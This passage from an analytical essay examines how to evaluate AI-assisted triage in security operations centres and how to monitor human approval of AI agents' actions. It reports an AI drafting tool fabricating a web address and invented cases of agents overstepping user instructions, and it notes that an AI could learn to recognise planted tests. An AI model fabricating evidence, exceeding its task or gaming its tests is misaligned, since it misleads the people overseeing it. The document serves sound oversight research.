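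The 2024 study also applies a 12-hour cut-off to resolution times. Cut-offs stop a few forgotten tickets from dominating the mean, but they can hide delays. If an incident that would once have taken 11 hours to resolve now takes 13, an analysis that excludes everything above 12 hours leaves it out of the average, which makes response look faster.

Resolution time would be hard to interpret even in a randomised study, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert about a real attack after two minutes also has a fast resolution time. A SOC can count faster resolution as an improvement only if it also knows that it isn't missing more attacks.

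In a second study, *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) report that AI adoption was associated with improvements in four other measures. Two are the number of alerts per security incident and the chance that someone reopens a closed incident. The others are the time taken to classify alerts about possible leaks of sensitive data and the time taken to resolve conflicts between device policies. They again warn that unobserved differences could explain the improvements.

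Reopened incidents come closest to measuring decision quality, since people often reopen an incident after finding a mistake. In the main analysis, adopters' chance of reopening an incident fell by 68.44%. Without the study's data filtering, it fell by only 18.90% (p = 0.137), a result consistent with anything from a fall of roughly 44% to a rise of 6%. The abstract describes the improvements in all four measures as robust, which is hard to reconcile with the unfiltered result.

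Even a reliable fall in reopenings could happen because analysts trust the AI and stop looking at closed incidents, so they find fewer mistakes. A SOC can rule this out by having experts review a fixed number of closed incidents each month and count how many they would reopen.

### What field studies have recorded

Three studies followed analysts while they used LLMs in their jobs. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed questions that staff asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024 at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' networks. In the study by Hahn and colleagues, two researchers joined a multinational company's SOC for six months and built tools with its analysts. Banstola and colleagues studied the Companion, the only one of these systems designed to carry out a whole triage investigation and draft the report.

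| | Use | Time and effort | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 3,090 questions from 45 volunteers | Not measured | Questions sorted by purpose, answers not scored |
| Hahn and colleagues | Regular for some analysts, occasional for others | Analysts reported savings | Not scored |
| Banstola and colleagues | 108 tickets from six analysts studied in detail | Assisted work timed, manual work estimated from memory | Compared with the AI's verdicts, correctness not checked |

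In the eSentire data, analysts asked an average of fewer than two questions each per week, and a few heavy users asked most of them. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the questions were about understanding commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. Use became more regular over the ten months, but so few questions could hardly have changed the average analyst's workload much.

Singh and colleagues found that analysts used GPT-4 to interpret evidence but seldom to reach a verdict. On its web page *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, presents this as a preference for evidence and context. It may also reflect GPT-4's limits. The model had no access to eSentire's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it often lacked the information needed for a verdict. CSIRO plans to follow up with two years of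 data and to compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

In the multinational's SOC, the first version of a tool for writing log searches disrupted analysts' work. It couldn't read the alert, so it filled searches with generic or invented values. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs and collected examples from the analysts, who then used the tool more. An evaluation of the first version would have been out of date within months. But analysts who help to build a tool may judge it generously. Hahn and colleagues did not measure performance under controlled conditions, so their study is better evidence of why analysts adopt a tool than of how much time it saves.

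The Companion study has the most detailed record of behaviour. Analysts tended to accept a draft almost whole or write their own report. In 59 of the 108 tickets, the final report kept at least 95% of the draft by a measure of text similarity, and in 28 it kept less than 75%. In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. They may have had information that resolved the uncertainty, as with the tunnel alerts, but anyone who later reads the closed ticket will find it more certain than the AI's draft.

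Three analysts closed enough tickets to compare their times. The first had a median time of 7.6 minutes with the Companion, and had estimated before the deployment that an ordinary ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. The second had a median of 9.9 minutes and had estimated 10 to 20. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes and had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is unclear whether this analyst saved any time. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50%, based partly on what analysts said afterwards.

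The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the time analysts spent working with the Companion. But analysts chose which tickets to give it, and if they chose the easy ones, the comparison overstates the saving. The novices in the Security Copilot trial greatly overestimated the time AI had saved them, which is another reason to treat these estimates with caution.

One of the Companion's drafts included a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. An analyst asked where it had come from and discovered that the Companion had fabricated it. This shows that one analyst checked one claim. Banstola and colleagues see it as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but the study could not count fabrications that everyone overlooked. A SOC needs a separate test for those, and for attacks that both the AI and the analyst missed.

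### Planting test attacks

One such test is to plant attacks in the live data and see whether the SOC finds them. Rosso and colleagues compare this to LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, which also has to show that it can detect rare events. With SAIBERSOC, their tool for planting attacks, the evaluator knows the addresses, timing and method of each attack, but the analysts don't.

Their experiment tested whether planted attacks could reveal the effect of a small change in a SOC's settings. The 124 students worked in 63 groups, each with 50 minutes to find two attacks hidden in recorded university traffic. About half the groups saw alerts from the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules, mainly ones that report policy violations such as the use of chat software. The planted attacks triggered none of those rules, so the evidence of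 an attack was the same in both conditions.

Of the groups using the default rules, 57% reported at least one of the attacks, compared with 71% of the groups using fewer rules. The quieter attack exploited a mail server and raised a single high-priority alert. The odds of reporting it were about three times higher with fewer rules (p = 0.03). The other attack raised several high-priority alerts, and reporting of it did not differ significantly between the two sets of rules. A SOC that plants only noisy attacks could therefore overlook a decline in its ability to find quiet ones.

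These detection rates don't apply to working analysts. The students knew that at least one attack was coming, and they weren't penalized for false reports. Rosso and colleagues also counted an attack as found if a report named the right attacker and victim, even if the group didn't understand the attack.

In a SOC with AI, the main benefit of planting attacks is that the evaluator can see where each one was lost. Suppose a SOC plants 40:

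| Stage | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 40 |
| Detection rules raise an alert | 36 |
| AI passes the alert to an analyst | 32 |
| Analyst escalates it | 28 |

The SOC caught 28 of the 40 planted attacks, or 70%. The detection rules, the AI and the analysts each missed four, so replacing the AI would prevent at most a third of the misses. With 40 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the overall catch rate runs from about 55% to 82%. The SOC would need to keep planting attacks for months to detect a moderate change.

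The results also depend on which attacks the SOC plants. An AI may detect a well-known public exploit and miss a new method, so the planted attacks should include unfamiliar ones and change over time. Test alerts should stay out of the AI's training data, or it may learn to recognise the tests. Someone who knows the schedule has to step in before an analyst disconnects a real server or calls a customer because of a fake intrusion. SAIBERSOC can also run in a separate copy of the environment, which is safer but may feel less like an ordinary shift.

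### Reviewing closed alerts

Planted attacks can't reveal a real attack that the AI has already closed. To look for those, experts can review a random sample of automatic closures. If they review *n* closures and find no missed attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of closures that are missed attacks is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*.

After 300 reviews with no miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. If the AI closed 100,000 alerts, there could be 1,000 missed attacks among them. Lowering the bound to 0.01%, or ten missed attacks, takes about 30,000 reviews with no miss. At 12 alerts an hour, that is 2,500 hours, which is more work than one analyst can do in a year.

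A small sample would probably contain no missed attacks if they were rare. If five of the 100,000 closures were real attacks, a sample of 300 would have a 1.5% chance of including one. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack they see. If they recognise 80%, the bound after 300 reviews that find no misses rises to 1.25%. Reviewers may recognise fewer if the logs are incomplete or if they know the AI called the alert harmless.

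Misses can be a small share of closed alerts even when recall is low. In the queue with 10 attacks in 100,000 alerts, an AI that closes everything has zero recall, but misses make up only 0.01% of its closures. Even 30,000 reviews without a miss would only lower the bound to about that share. Reviewing closures is a good way to find common mistakes, such as a rule the AI always misreads, but planted attacks are a better way to estimate recall.

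Reviewers can find more misses in the same time by sampling risky closures more heavily. Risk might depend on how important the machine is, how new the detection rule is, or whether the AI was uncertain. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 closures are risky, and experts review 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 95,000. They find four missed attacks, all among the risky closures. Because they reviewed one in five risky closures, each miss they found represents about five, and the best estimate is 20 missed attacks in total. Applying the overall rate of four in 2,000 to all closures would give 200, because it ignores the heavier sampling of risky closures.

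Reviewers found no misses in the 1,000 ordinary closures they checked, but this result leaves more uncertainty than the four misses do. The upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.3%, or 285 missed attacks among 95,000 ordinary closures. Reviewers should keep sampling these closures even if they look safe, because the AI may be confidently wrong about an attack that nobody considered risky. When reviewers find a miss, they should search for similar closures and stop automatic closure for that type of alert until they know the cause.

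A SOC that reviews 300 closures a month reviews 3,600 in a year. If it finds no misses, the bound falls to about 0.08%, provided the model, the alerts and the attacks have stayed much the same. After a major update, the earlier reviews are only weak evidence about the current model.

### Reviewing AI agents' actions

People who supervise AI agents do a job much like triage. An agent asks to run a command, send an email or change a file, and a person approves or blocks it. Approving an unacceptable action corresponds to missing an attack, and blocking an acceptable one corresponds to a false alarm. Some companies also let a program approve low-risk actions, which is similar to closing alerts automatically.

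The developer of an agent can easily calculate an approval rate from its logs. If *u* is the share of requests that are unacceptable, *b* the share of those that the reviewer blocks, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer blocks, then

approval rate = 1 − *u* × *b* − (1 − *u*) × *f*

Very different combinations of agent and reviewer can have the same rate. Each of these invented cases has 1,000 requests:

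| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable requests | 30 | 150 | 2 |
| Unacceptable requests blocked | 28 | 40 | 0 |
| Acceptable requests blocked | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Unacceptable requests approved | 2 | 110 | 2 |

In case A, the reviewer catches nearly all the unacceptable requests. In case B, the agent often oversteps, and the reviewer approves most of those requests. In case C, the agent is nearly always right, and the reviewer blocks only harmless requests. A high approval rate is therefore not enough to conclude that the agent is good or that the reviewer is careless.

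The approval rate also depends on which requests reach the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in case A lets the agent read files without asking, which removes 800 acceptable requests that they always approved. They still block 40 of the remaining 200, so the approval rate falls from 96% to 80%, although the agent and the reviewer behave as before. Anyone comparing two products by approval rate would need to know which actions require approval in each.

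The measures used for triage are more informative. Developers can record requests per hour and the time spent on each, and check whether reviewers catch fewer unacceptable requests late in a session. A two-second approval may be fine for a file search, but for deleting a database it suggests that nobody read the request. To measure over-reliance, developers can plant unacceptable requests, record which ones reviewers approve, and block those before they take effect. Experts can also review a random sample of approved actions, including those approved by a program, and sample irreversible actions more heavily.

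Labelling these actions is harder than labelling many alerts, because whether a command is right depends on the task. Deleting a folder is acceptable if the user asked for it, but it is an overreach if the user asked only for a summary of its contents. Experts have to judge each action against the user's instructions. The reviewer has to do the same, but may see only the command and the agent's reason for it.

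A test of human approval also needs to compare it with other ways to control the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval by a person, automatic operation, and rules that users write in advance. The first two groups had 34 and 44 participants. If each person contributed one yes-or-no result and about half the results were failures, the difference between those groups would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. More participants and several planted requests per person could narrow that margin.
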